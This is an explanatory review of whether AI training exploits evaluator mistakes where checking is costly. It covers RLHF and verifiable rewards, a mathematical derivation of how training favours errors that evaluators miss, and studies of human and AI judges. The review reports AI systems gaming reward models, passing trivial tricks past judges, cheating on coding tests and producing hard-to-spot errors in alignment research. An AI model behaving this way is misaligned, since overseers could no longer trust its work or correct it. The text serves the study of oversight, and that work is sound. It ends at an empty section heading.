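# Does optimization exploit evaluators where checking is costly?

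## Proxies, evaluators and the cost of a check

Developers train and select AI systems by scoring what the systems produce. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants, such as a correct program or sound medical advice. An *evaluator* assigns the score, and can be a person, a second AI model or a suite of automatic tests. Every kind of evaluator sometimes accepts wrong work. Some AI safety researchers argue that these mistakes cluster where a proper check takes a lot of effort or money, and that training will therefore steer systems towards producing work that is wrongly accepted.

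A reviewer might have ten minutes to approve or reject a short program such as a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating this on the rest. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in the seventeen-line binary search in Java's standard library. One line adds two positions in the list and halves the sum to find the middle. Java stores these positions as whole numbers no larger than 2³¹ − 1, and a sum above that limit turns negative, so the program fails. This happens only when the list has about a billion entries or more. The bug was in the library for about nine years before it broke a user's program. A textbook version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested contained the same bug for two decades.

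A reviewer would probably not find the bug in ten minutes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that experienced student programmers checking code wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, and that these tests were simple and avoided inputs such as very large numbers. The binary search passes any test of that kind, so a reviewer who works this way will approve it. The ten minutes are the *review budget*, the time or computation that the evaluator actually gets for one output.

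### From scores to training

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y given request x. Training changes these probabilities, and two methods matter here.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a *reward model*, which assigns a number r(x, y) to any answer y to a request x. The usual recipe treats σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) as the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adjusts the reward model to give high probability to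 the choices people made. If y₁ scores two points higher than y₂, for instance, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ is about 88%. In the last step, the language model (the *policy*) generates new answers, the reward model scores them without anyone needing to look at them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the other method, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents the change as an attempt to stop policies from gaming the reward model. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, points out that the method works only where somebody can verify outputs objectively, and that even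 there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Developers now commonly use both methods on the same model.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training a policy on the results of automatic checks. The policy writes several responses to one problem, and each response gets a score of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight programs and two pass the tests. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training then makes programs like the passing ones more likely. If one of the two passing programs contains Bloch's bug, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one.

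### Three layers of reward

RLHF puts two substitutes between the policy and the thing developers want. Wen and colleagues, who studied what such training does to human reviewers, distinguish three layers:

- The *true standard* is what developers really want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training on a large scale.
- *Human approval* is the verdict of one person working against the clock, who takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors and tends to favour answers that are assertive or long.
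- The *training reward* is a cheap automatic imitation of that person, in most cases a reward model.

In the programming task, a program met the true standard if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average, which people had written without time pressure. Human approval was a reviewer's verdict reached in ten minutes. The training reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The true standard correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the two-test reward predicted what hurried reviewers would approve better than the true standard did.

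The same arrangement appears with AI judges. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial questions. They rank evaluators from an unattainable oracle, through strong and expensive "golden" judges, to the cheap judges that supply the training reward. The golden judges serve as a *reference standard*, the slower or more exact check against which researchers count an evaluator's mistakes. A reference standard can also be wrong. Two specialists found no errors in 50 verdicts by one of the golden judges, which is reassuring, but the sample is small, and any mistake that the golden and cheap judges share would count as agreement.

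A gap between the layers can be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the score is incomplete, but a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If only the attic earns a point, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so a higher score can mean fewer clean rooms. The paper calls a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the opposite order.

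An *exploit* is an output, or a type of output, that scores well with the evaluator but is bad by the true standard. Training can reinforce an exploit only if it appears among the responses sampled from the policy. An exploit's *reachability* is how likely the policy is to produce it often enough for the reinforcement to take hold.

### Misses and false rejections

An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, P(accept | wrong), which most papers call the false positive rate. The *false rejection rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, P(reject | correct). Only misses create exploits, because they reward the policy for wrong outputs, while false rejections withhold reward for correct ones.

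An evaluator is *optimistic* if its scores are on average above the true value and *pessimistic* if they are below it. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey by Gupta and Joshi had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no misses, so it is pessimistic. An AI judge had a miss rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. At those rates, the judge is optimistic when fewer than about two thirds of the policy's answers are correct.

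The miss rate is also easy to confuse with the share of approved work that is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of wrong outputs (the miss rate) and rejects 10% of correct ones (the false rejection rate). On easy tasks, where 80 of 100 outputs are correct, the reviewer approves 72 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones, so about 8% of the approved work is wrong. On hard tasks, where 20 of 100 are correct, the same reviewer approves 18 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones, so about 57% is wrong. Hard tasks often take long to check, so a high share of wrong work among approvals on slow-to-check tasks does not by itself establish that the evaluator has a higher miss rate there.

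### What "costly to verify" can mean

People who call an output "costly to verify" may mean that a complete check would take a lot of resources, that the check in use does, or that the evaluator misses a lot within its budget.

The *full cost*, or *verification cost* in the strict sense, is the time, skill or computation needed to establish whether an output is really correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated it in *On the reliability of programs* for a machine that multiplies 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, but there are 2⁵⁴ of them, so trying them all at 2¹⁴ per second would take roughly 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that anyone who wants assurance has to study how the mechanism works inside.

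The full verification cost therefore depends on the method and on who is checking. No one can run a binary search on every possible list, but a programmer who has met number overflow before may spot Bloch's bug within a minute of reading. Finding an error is also different from proving that none exists. *Checkability*, the opposite of verification cost, is how easily somebody can detect the errors in an output. Bloch's bug can be detected with a single test on a long enough list.

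The *running cost* is the effort needed to perform the check actually in use, and it can be tiny because someone has done the work beforehand. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives answer keys and test cases as examples of such work. A test suite that takes little effort to run can take a great deal to make complete, as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, shows. A computer runs its tests unaided, but to select the 500 problems OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and flaws still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, in which 59.4% had material defects in their tests or descriptions. The share in the full set may well be lower, since the auditors chose problems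 that had given trouble. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected many valid solutions.

Judges that cost more to run are also not proportionately more accurate. On a medical benchmark, Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 tasks at $133.20 with the golden judge Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B, and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. Opus processed only about four times as much text as Gemma, so most of the 300-fold difference between them came from the price per unit of text. Across the study's settings, models trained with Gemma scored on average one point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best judge for each setting. Plesner and colleagues did not train any model with a golden judge, so it is unknown what difference the extra spending would have made. A very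 weak judge did harm training in some runs.

That leaves the *miss rate at the review budget actually given*, m(b), which is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts with budget b. For the binary search, m(b) may be high at ten minutes and much lower after a day with a large computer. In other work, m(b) barely changes as the budget grows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines "hard-to-supervise" tasks as ones that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It cites the nineteenth-century physicists who accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. Reviewers who shared that belief would have passed papers that relied on it, however many hours they had. Misses caused by too small a budget therefore need a different remedy from misses caused by flawed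 judgement.

Others have also treated the cost of a check as separate from its accuracy. Wei lists speed and low noise as separate properties of a task that suits AI training, and in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) require a good verifier to be sound, cheap and robust under optimization. Costs also change over time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a successor benchmark in which AI agents inspected code and ran tests to find faulty problems. The company says this work was previously too costly or impractical on a large scale.

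### Three claims and what would count against them

The view that optimization exploits evaluators where checking is costly combines two claims about what happens. People often infer a third claim from them about what to do.

The *error claim* is that evaluators, on the budgets they have, miss a larger share of wrong outputs where the full cost of a check is high. It would count against the claim if miss rates stayed level as the full cost rose, or if most misses had other causes, such as inattention to obvious errors or badly written instructions. The comparison has to use miss rates because the share of bad work among approvals rises with difficulty even when the evaluator performs equally well on easy and hard tasks.

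The *exploitation claim* is that training moves a policy towards errors that are costly to check and not towards others. Bowkis and colleagues argue for a similar claim, that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Bloch's bug is not evidence for or against the exploitation claim, because it was an honest mistake that survived review and no scoring process had selected for it. A set of training runs whose exploits were mostly easy to detect would count against the claim. Gupta and Joshi cite one such exploit, in which AI judges approved a response consisting only of a colon, which a person could reject at a glance. They conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. If that holds generally, reachability determines which errors training exploits,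 and the cost of checking matters only so far as it correlates with reachability.

The *allocation claim* is that developers should put their oversight effort where checking costs most. It could hold even if the exploitation claim is false. If evaluators miss more where checking is costly, bad work gets through there whether or not training selects for it, and extra review may be worth paying for. The allocation claim fails if developers would prevent more harm by spending the same money on random audits, on closing cheap loopholes, or on the outputs whose failure would do the most damage. It could fail even if the other two claims were true, because an additional hour on a very expensive check may hardly lower the miss rate.

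## Why optimization should favour the errors that evaluators miss

In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the fullest recent statement of the exploitation claim. They examined a leading plan for *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Under this plan, AI agents take over more of the research as they improve. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken conclusion that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work on purpose.

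### The argument about automated alignment research

The plan's main product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

Two parts of this work are especially hard to check. Developers cannot test an agent in situations where it could do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. The first hard part is judging how much the results reveal about the real agent, and the second is combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong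 for the same reason.

Human judgement has systematic flaws on questions that are hard to check, and training on human feedback teaches a model to satisfy that judgement even where it is flawed. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that training optimizes AI research for approval more strongly, so that its errors are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". They add that continued optimization could make errors increasingly hard to spot.

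They give four more reasons, none of which depends on optimization, to expect errors that are hard to catch. Agents may make mistakes that people would not. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and they will produce so much work that reviewers will have less time for each piece. So if reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, that alone will not show that optimization is the cause.

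In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They support their claim that optimization favours errors evaluators miss with reasoning rather than experiments. The errors they cite from current models include false mathematical proofs and attempts to cheat on coding tests, and they concede that many of these are still fairly easy to catch.

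When Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that people discount work they do not trust. If researchers know that AI-written papers contain hidden errors, millions of such papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is a good reply to the prediction of overconfidence, but it does not dispute the claim about errors, since the commenter also expects readers to be unable to locate them. Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought that engineers could measure more of the problem than the paper suggests, for example by recording which situations a set of tests has covered.

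Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is more hopeful about the large part of alignment research that consists of ordinary experiments, which Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is consistent with this view. It reports success on ten known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

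### Filtering

The mathematics behind the argument applies to any evaluator, and part of it needs no training at all. Suppose that a fraction fₖ of a model's wrong outputs are errors of type k, and that the evaluator accepts a share mₖ of them. Type k then makes up this share of the errors that get through:

fₖmₖ / (f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …)

Suppose 80% of a model's errors are obvious and 20% are subtle, and a reviewer accepts 5% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Out of 100 wrong outputs, 4 with obvious errors and 12 with subtle errors pass. Subtle errors make up 20% of all errors but 75% of the accepted ones, even though the model has not changed. Software testers have known about this effect for decades. Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) calls it the pesticide paradox, in which every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot catch.

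The size of the effect depends on the ratio between miss rates, which can be much smaller than the ratio between detection rates. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied answer keys written by language models. A key can contain a wrong answer, which a reviewer can see and question, or it can lack a correct one, which a reviewer can notice only by working out the list again. Models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After a correction for false alarms on sound keys, the detection rates were about 30% and 9%, so the miss rates were about 70% and 91%. At those rates, one review of an even mix of the two errors would raise omissions modestly, from 50% to 57% of the remaining errors, and five independent reviews would raise them to 79%. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong additions by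 ten to one, but models also make more omissions to begin with, so filtering may explain little of that ratio.

Developers also filter when they have a model write programs until one passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the benefit of further attempts soon shrinks, and can turn negative if wrong programs that pass cause harm. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This can happen even if the miss rate is the same on every task, and it does not by itself change the mix of errors. With the reviewer above, subtle errors make up 75% of accepted errors on both easy and hard tasks, as long as they make up 20% of errors before review in each case.

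### Training

Developers usually want a higher average score without letting the policy drift too far from where it started, because a policy that drifts far may lose abilities it had. A standard way to balance the two aims is to choose the probabilities p(y) that maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of output y for some request, and r(y) is the output's average score. The second sum is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the policy has not moved and grows as it moves away. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small transfer of probability from one output to another must leave the total unchanged, which requires r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every output. Solving for p(y) gives

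p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with p₀ as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. The formula applies both to rewards based on human preferences and to automatic checks, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, because the two differ only in where r comes from.

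If the evaluator gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average score of a wrong output is simply its miss rate. For two types of error, j and k, the formula implies that

pₖ / pⱼ = (p₀ₖ / p₀ⱼ) × exp((mₖ − mⱼ)/β).

Training therefore always shifts the mix of errors towards the type that the evaluator misses more often. If β is 0.2 and the evaluator misses 60% of subtle errors and 5% of obvious ones, training multiplies the ratio of subtle to obvious errors by nearly 16.

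*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology to describe how the probabilities of outputs change during training. A type of output becomes more common while its score is above the policy's current average and less common while it is below. Each step multiplies the probability of an output by an exponential of its score. If the scores stay the same, many steps have the same effect as one calculation with a smaller β, so training for many steps works like training with a weak penalty.

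### A worked example

The table applies the same invented miss rates to an easy task and a hard one. The evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs, 5% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle errors, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the three starting probabilities by exp(4.5) ≈ 90, exp(0.25) ≈ 1.3 and exp(3) ≈ 20, then rescales them to add up to 100%.

| | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Subtle share of all errors |
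|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 60% | 32% | 8% | 20% |
| Easy task, after training | 96.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 80% |
| Hard task, before training | 5% | 76% | 19% | 20% |
| Hard task, after training | 48% | 11% | 41% | 80% |

Optimization increases the share of errors that are subtle, and errors end up equally concentrated on both tasks. But a user meets subtle errors less than half as often as before on the easy task, and more than twice as often on the hard one. Subtle errors become a larger share of all errors whenever the evaluator misses them more often than obvious ones. They become more common overall only if their miss rate exceeds β log Z, a kind of average score that gives extra weight to high-scoring outputs. This threshold is about 0.81 on the easy task, where correct answers are already common, and 0.45 on the hard one. The miss rate for subtle errors is 0.60,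 which exceeds the threshold only on the hard task.

On the hard task, the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls from 77% to 37%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who saw only the approved work. But the evaluator also approves far more outputs than before, so the number of wrong outputs it approves rises from about 15 to 25 per 100 produced.

In this example, subtle errors become more common and then rarer as optimization gets stronger (lower β). On the hard task, they peak at about 43% of outputs when β is near 0.25, then fall to 16% at a β of 0.1 and to under 1% at 0.05, because correct outputs have the highest acceptance rate and eventually displace them. The share of errors that are subtle keeps growing throughout, and exceeds 98% at a β of 0.1.

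### What the argument assumes

Optimization can favour an exploit only if the policy already has some chance of producing it. In the formula, an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their model of GRPO. A very rare exploit also stays rare. With scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.2, no output can become more than about 148 times as likely as it was, so an exploit that starts at one in a million stays below 0.015%. Experiments broadly support this assumption. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, errors that the policy could exploit made training stall or collapse, while random errors mostly slowed it down. Bowkis and colleagues' argument probably meets the condition easily, since a model can make ordinary reasoning mistakes without discovering an unusual trick.

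To win in the long run, the exploit must also outscore the honest alternative. Rad and colleagues assume that the evaluator accepts all types of wrong answer at the same rate. If it accepts correct answers at a higher rate, training in their model eventually removes the wrong ones, and noise only slows this down. Until then, the remaining wrong answers spread evenly across types because the evaluator misses all types equally.

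That reassuring result can fail when miss rates differ. Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs, 5% of obvious errors and 95% of subtle ones. If subtle errors start as a fifth of all errors, the overall miss rate is only 23%, so the evaluator looks good before training. But as obvious errors disappear, the overall miss rate rises towards 95%, and with enough optimization subtle errors displace the correct answers. A developer who measured the evaluator's accuracy only at the start would not anticipate this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that on three sets of programming problems, the false positive rate varied with the accuracy of the model that wrote the programs, which is further evidence that a set of tests does not have a fixed miss rate.

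False rejections also reduce the reward for correct work. Chen and colleagues found that test suites written by language models accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, often because the models had added requirements that were not in the task. If the evaluator in the worked example accepted 40% of correct outputs instead of 90%, with the same miss rates, training on the hard task would end with 7% correct outputs and 74% subtle errors.

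The cost of checking affects these results only through the miss rate, so the exploitation claim depends on the error claim, that evaluators miss more errors where checking is costly. Let cₖ be the cost of a proper check for errors of type k. Filtering changes the average cost of checking an error by Cov(c, m) / E[m], where E[m] is the average miss rate and Cov(c, m) is the covariance between cost and miss rate among the errors the model makes. The average cost rises if costly errors tend to have higher miss rates, and falls if they tend to have lower ones. The same is true of each small step of training.

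The easiest error to detect can grow faster than errors that take real work to find, which reverses the expected pattern. Suppose that 1% of outputs on the hard task, previously counted as obvious errors, are a trick like the single colon that fooled AI judges, and that the evaluator always accepts it. With β at 0.2, training makes the trick 14 times as common, while subtle errors do not quite double. With β at 0.05, the trick makes up 59% of all outputs.

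### Neglect in the multitask model

Economists studied a related problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost, and the employer benefits from that effort. The employer sees only noisy measurements of some of the effort's effects, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measurements. In the version they use most, the personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other. The worker therefore puts effort where it pays best, and a bonus for one task draws effort away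 from tasks that the employer measures badly or not at all.

Their example is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable. This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide their effort as the owner asks. Bonuses are also less harmful when the tasks are complementary. If teaching basic skills makes advanced ones easier to teach, rewarding the first can improve both.

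Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They treat quality as a list of dimensions, only some of which the evaluator scores, and assume that the AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among them. The system gives weight λ to the evaluator's score and 1 − λ to what the developer wants. Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, the evaluator scores only one, λ is one half, and quality in each dimension grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split would be best for the developer, but the system puts 80% of its effort into the scored dimension.

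Wang and Huang expect this to get worse as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality dimensions that the evaluator covers falls towards zero. However, this share does not show how much the uncovered dimensions matter. If most pairs rarely interact harmfully, an evaluator could cover few of them and still catch most of the damage.

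The multitask model mainly predicts neglect, while Bowkis and colleagues predict errors that pass inspection. A program without documentation is an example of neglect if the tests do not cover documentation, since anyone who looked for it would quickly see that it was missing. A subtle bug can pass inspection because the evaluator checked whether the program works and reached the wrong answer. Neglect can be common even when it is easy to detect, because nobody has scored that part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges a risk of this kind. It checks whether its methods preserve ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and warns that they may damage abilities it did not measure.

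The economic model partly covers deception. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that workers may manipulate a measure, such as by altering accounting figures, and mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test in 1989. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, can involve both neglect and deception. In Wang and Huang's account, raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, so training puts too much weight on pleasing the user and too little on accuracy. Neglecting accuracy leads to mistakes, which raters are more likely to miss because the tone is pleasing.

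Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing a policy's errors before and after training, using a reference standard that catches subtle errors as reliably as obvious ones. If training only reduces the effort spent on accuracy, both kinds of error should become more common, and there is no particular reason for their proportions to change. If training selects for approval, the share of errors that are subtle should rise, even when the total number of errors falls.

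## How often people and AI judges miss errors in long, subtle or specialised work

Researchers can test the error claim without training a model, by measuring how often an evaluator misses errors. Ideally, the outputs being evaluated differ in only one respect, such as length, so that a change in the miss rate can have only one cause. Few studies manage this, and those that come closest test AI judges, because a model can easily repeat the same review under new conditions.

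### Paid reviewers and crowdworkers

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran an early test of human reviewers at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into short programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI critics did, even though the inserted bugs were supposed to be ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

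McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why reviewers missed bugs, in order of importance. The reviewers made few comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge the task needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. Missing knowledge and hard bugs both fit the error claim. Short reviews may not, because a reviewer who stops after a few comments can also overlook errors that are easy to check for.

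The same study shows how much a measured miss rate depends on the reference standard. Among answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", a second contractor working without help rated only 6% poorly. When contractors could read an AI critic's objection, they marked down 24%, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the second covers only answers to which the critic had objected. Still, using a second unaided reviewer as the reference standard would probably have undercounted misses.

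Human reviewers also make mistakes when checking AI-written text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The workers spent about two minutes on each text. The researchers examined 108 of the marks and judged 49 (45%) fully correct. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong label, and 31 were simply wrong.

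These are false alarms and wrong labels, so the 45% doesn't directly measure how many errors the workers overlooked. However, where the researchers judged an AI model's mark correct, human annotators had marked only about half of the same characters under any label. Disagreement about where an error begins and ends probably explains part of that gap, but the gap also suggests that people missed many real errors.

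### Length

Long outputs seem to be harder for AI judges. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions averaged about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and people with postgraduate degrees marked the faulty sections. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, missed 43% of the faulty sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Judges that read a whole solution at once did markedly worse on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. Reward models that scored one section at a time did about equally well on long and short solutions, but they were less accurate overall.

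*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar decline with records of AI agents using tools. On the longest quarter of the records, judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points on finding the first error. Accuracy generally fell less for leading models than for small ones. The drop was larger for finding the first error partly because a judge must also be right about every step before it. A judge that is right about each step 95% of the time will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time, and twenty in a row about 36%.

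Neither study isolates the effect of length, because harder problems tend to produce longer solutions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes a small check which suggests that length does little to reduce a judge's accuracy once someone has split the answer into separate claims. An AI judge assessed 500 facts and was 92% accurate on those from short answers and 94% on those from long ones. The reward models that worked section by section were similarly steady.

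For people, the closest comparison is between shorter and longer source texts. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to check one-line hotel advertisements against the hotels' descriptions, with separate groups for shorter and longer descriptions. Experts re-examined a sample of 60 marked errors and found that just over half were not errors. These false alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as false. If so, longer descriptions led these workers to reject more correct work, which is the opposite of what the claim about missed errors predicts.

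In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Tu, Ni and Bi came closer to a controlled test. Ten AI judges assessed the same answers twice, first without and then with the reasoning that had led to them. The table gives error rates for four of the judges on 500 factual questions, calculated from the study's figures. A small model wrote the answers, and 77% of them were wrong.

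| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The extra text made the weakest judge much easier to fool and helped two of the strong ones catch errors, although Claude also began to reject almost half of the correct answers. The effect of more text therefore depends on whether the judge can use it, and also on who wrote it. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, reading the reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers.

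### Subtlety and difficulty

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of these factors, counts against the simple claim that judges miss more errors on harder problems. It used 15 models both to solve 4,444 problems with known answers and to judge the solutions, and sorted the problems into four groups by how often the models solved them. On harder problems, judges accepted fewer correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend.

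Judges caught errors by weak models more often than errors by strong ones, plausibly because the rest of a strong model's work is sound, so less of it looks wrong. This finding supports the error claim if costly checking means subtle errors, but not if it means problems that are hard to solve.

AI judges also miss errors in mathematical proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, and then 29 AI judges graded the same steps. The miss rates given here are calculated from two different averages the paper reports of each judge's accuracy on correct and faulty steps. GPT-5, the best judge, missed at most about 21% of the faulty steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 22%, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and GPT-4.1 about 86%. The weakest judges accepted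 nearly every step.

The three models that wrote the solutions also served as judges, and all three found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was also the weakest of the three at writing proofs. In one case, Gemini proved an equation for a single value and then treated it as true for all values, and a fairly strong open judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. These judges date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones are probably better, so the differences between conditions matter more here than the rates themselves.

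How often judges miss errors also depends on the kind of error. In the study by He and colleagues, most judges were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors, where the whole approach is wrong. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors, on a measure that combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A judge that checks each line can catch a wrong calculation but miss a wrong strategy, because every line may be correct.

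*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could pick the correct one of two chains of reasoning. Most scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The task was significantly harder for them when the same model had written both chains in a similar style and at a similar length than when different models had written them.

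### Specialist knowledge

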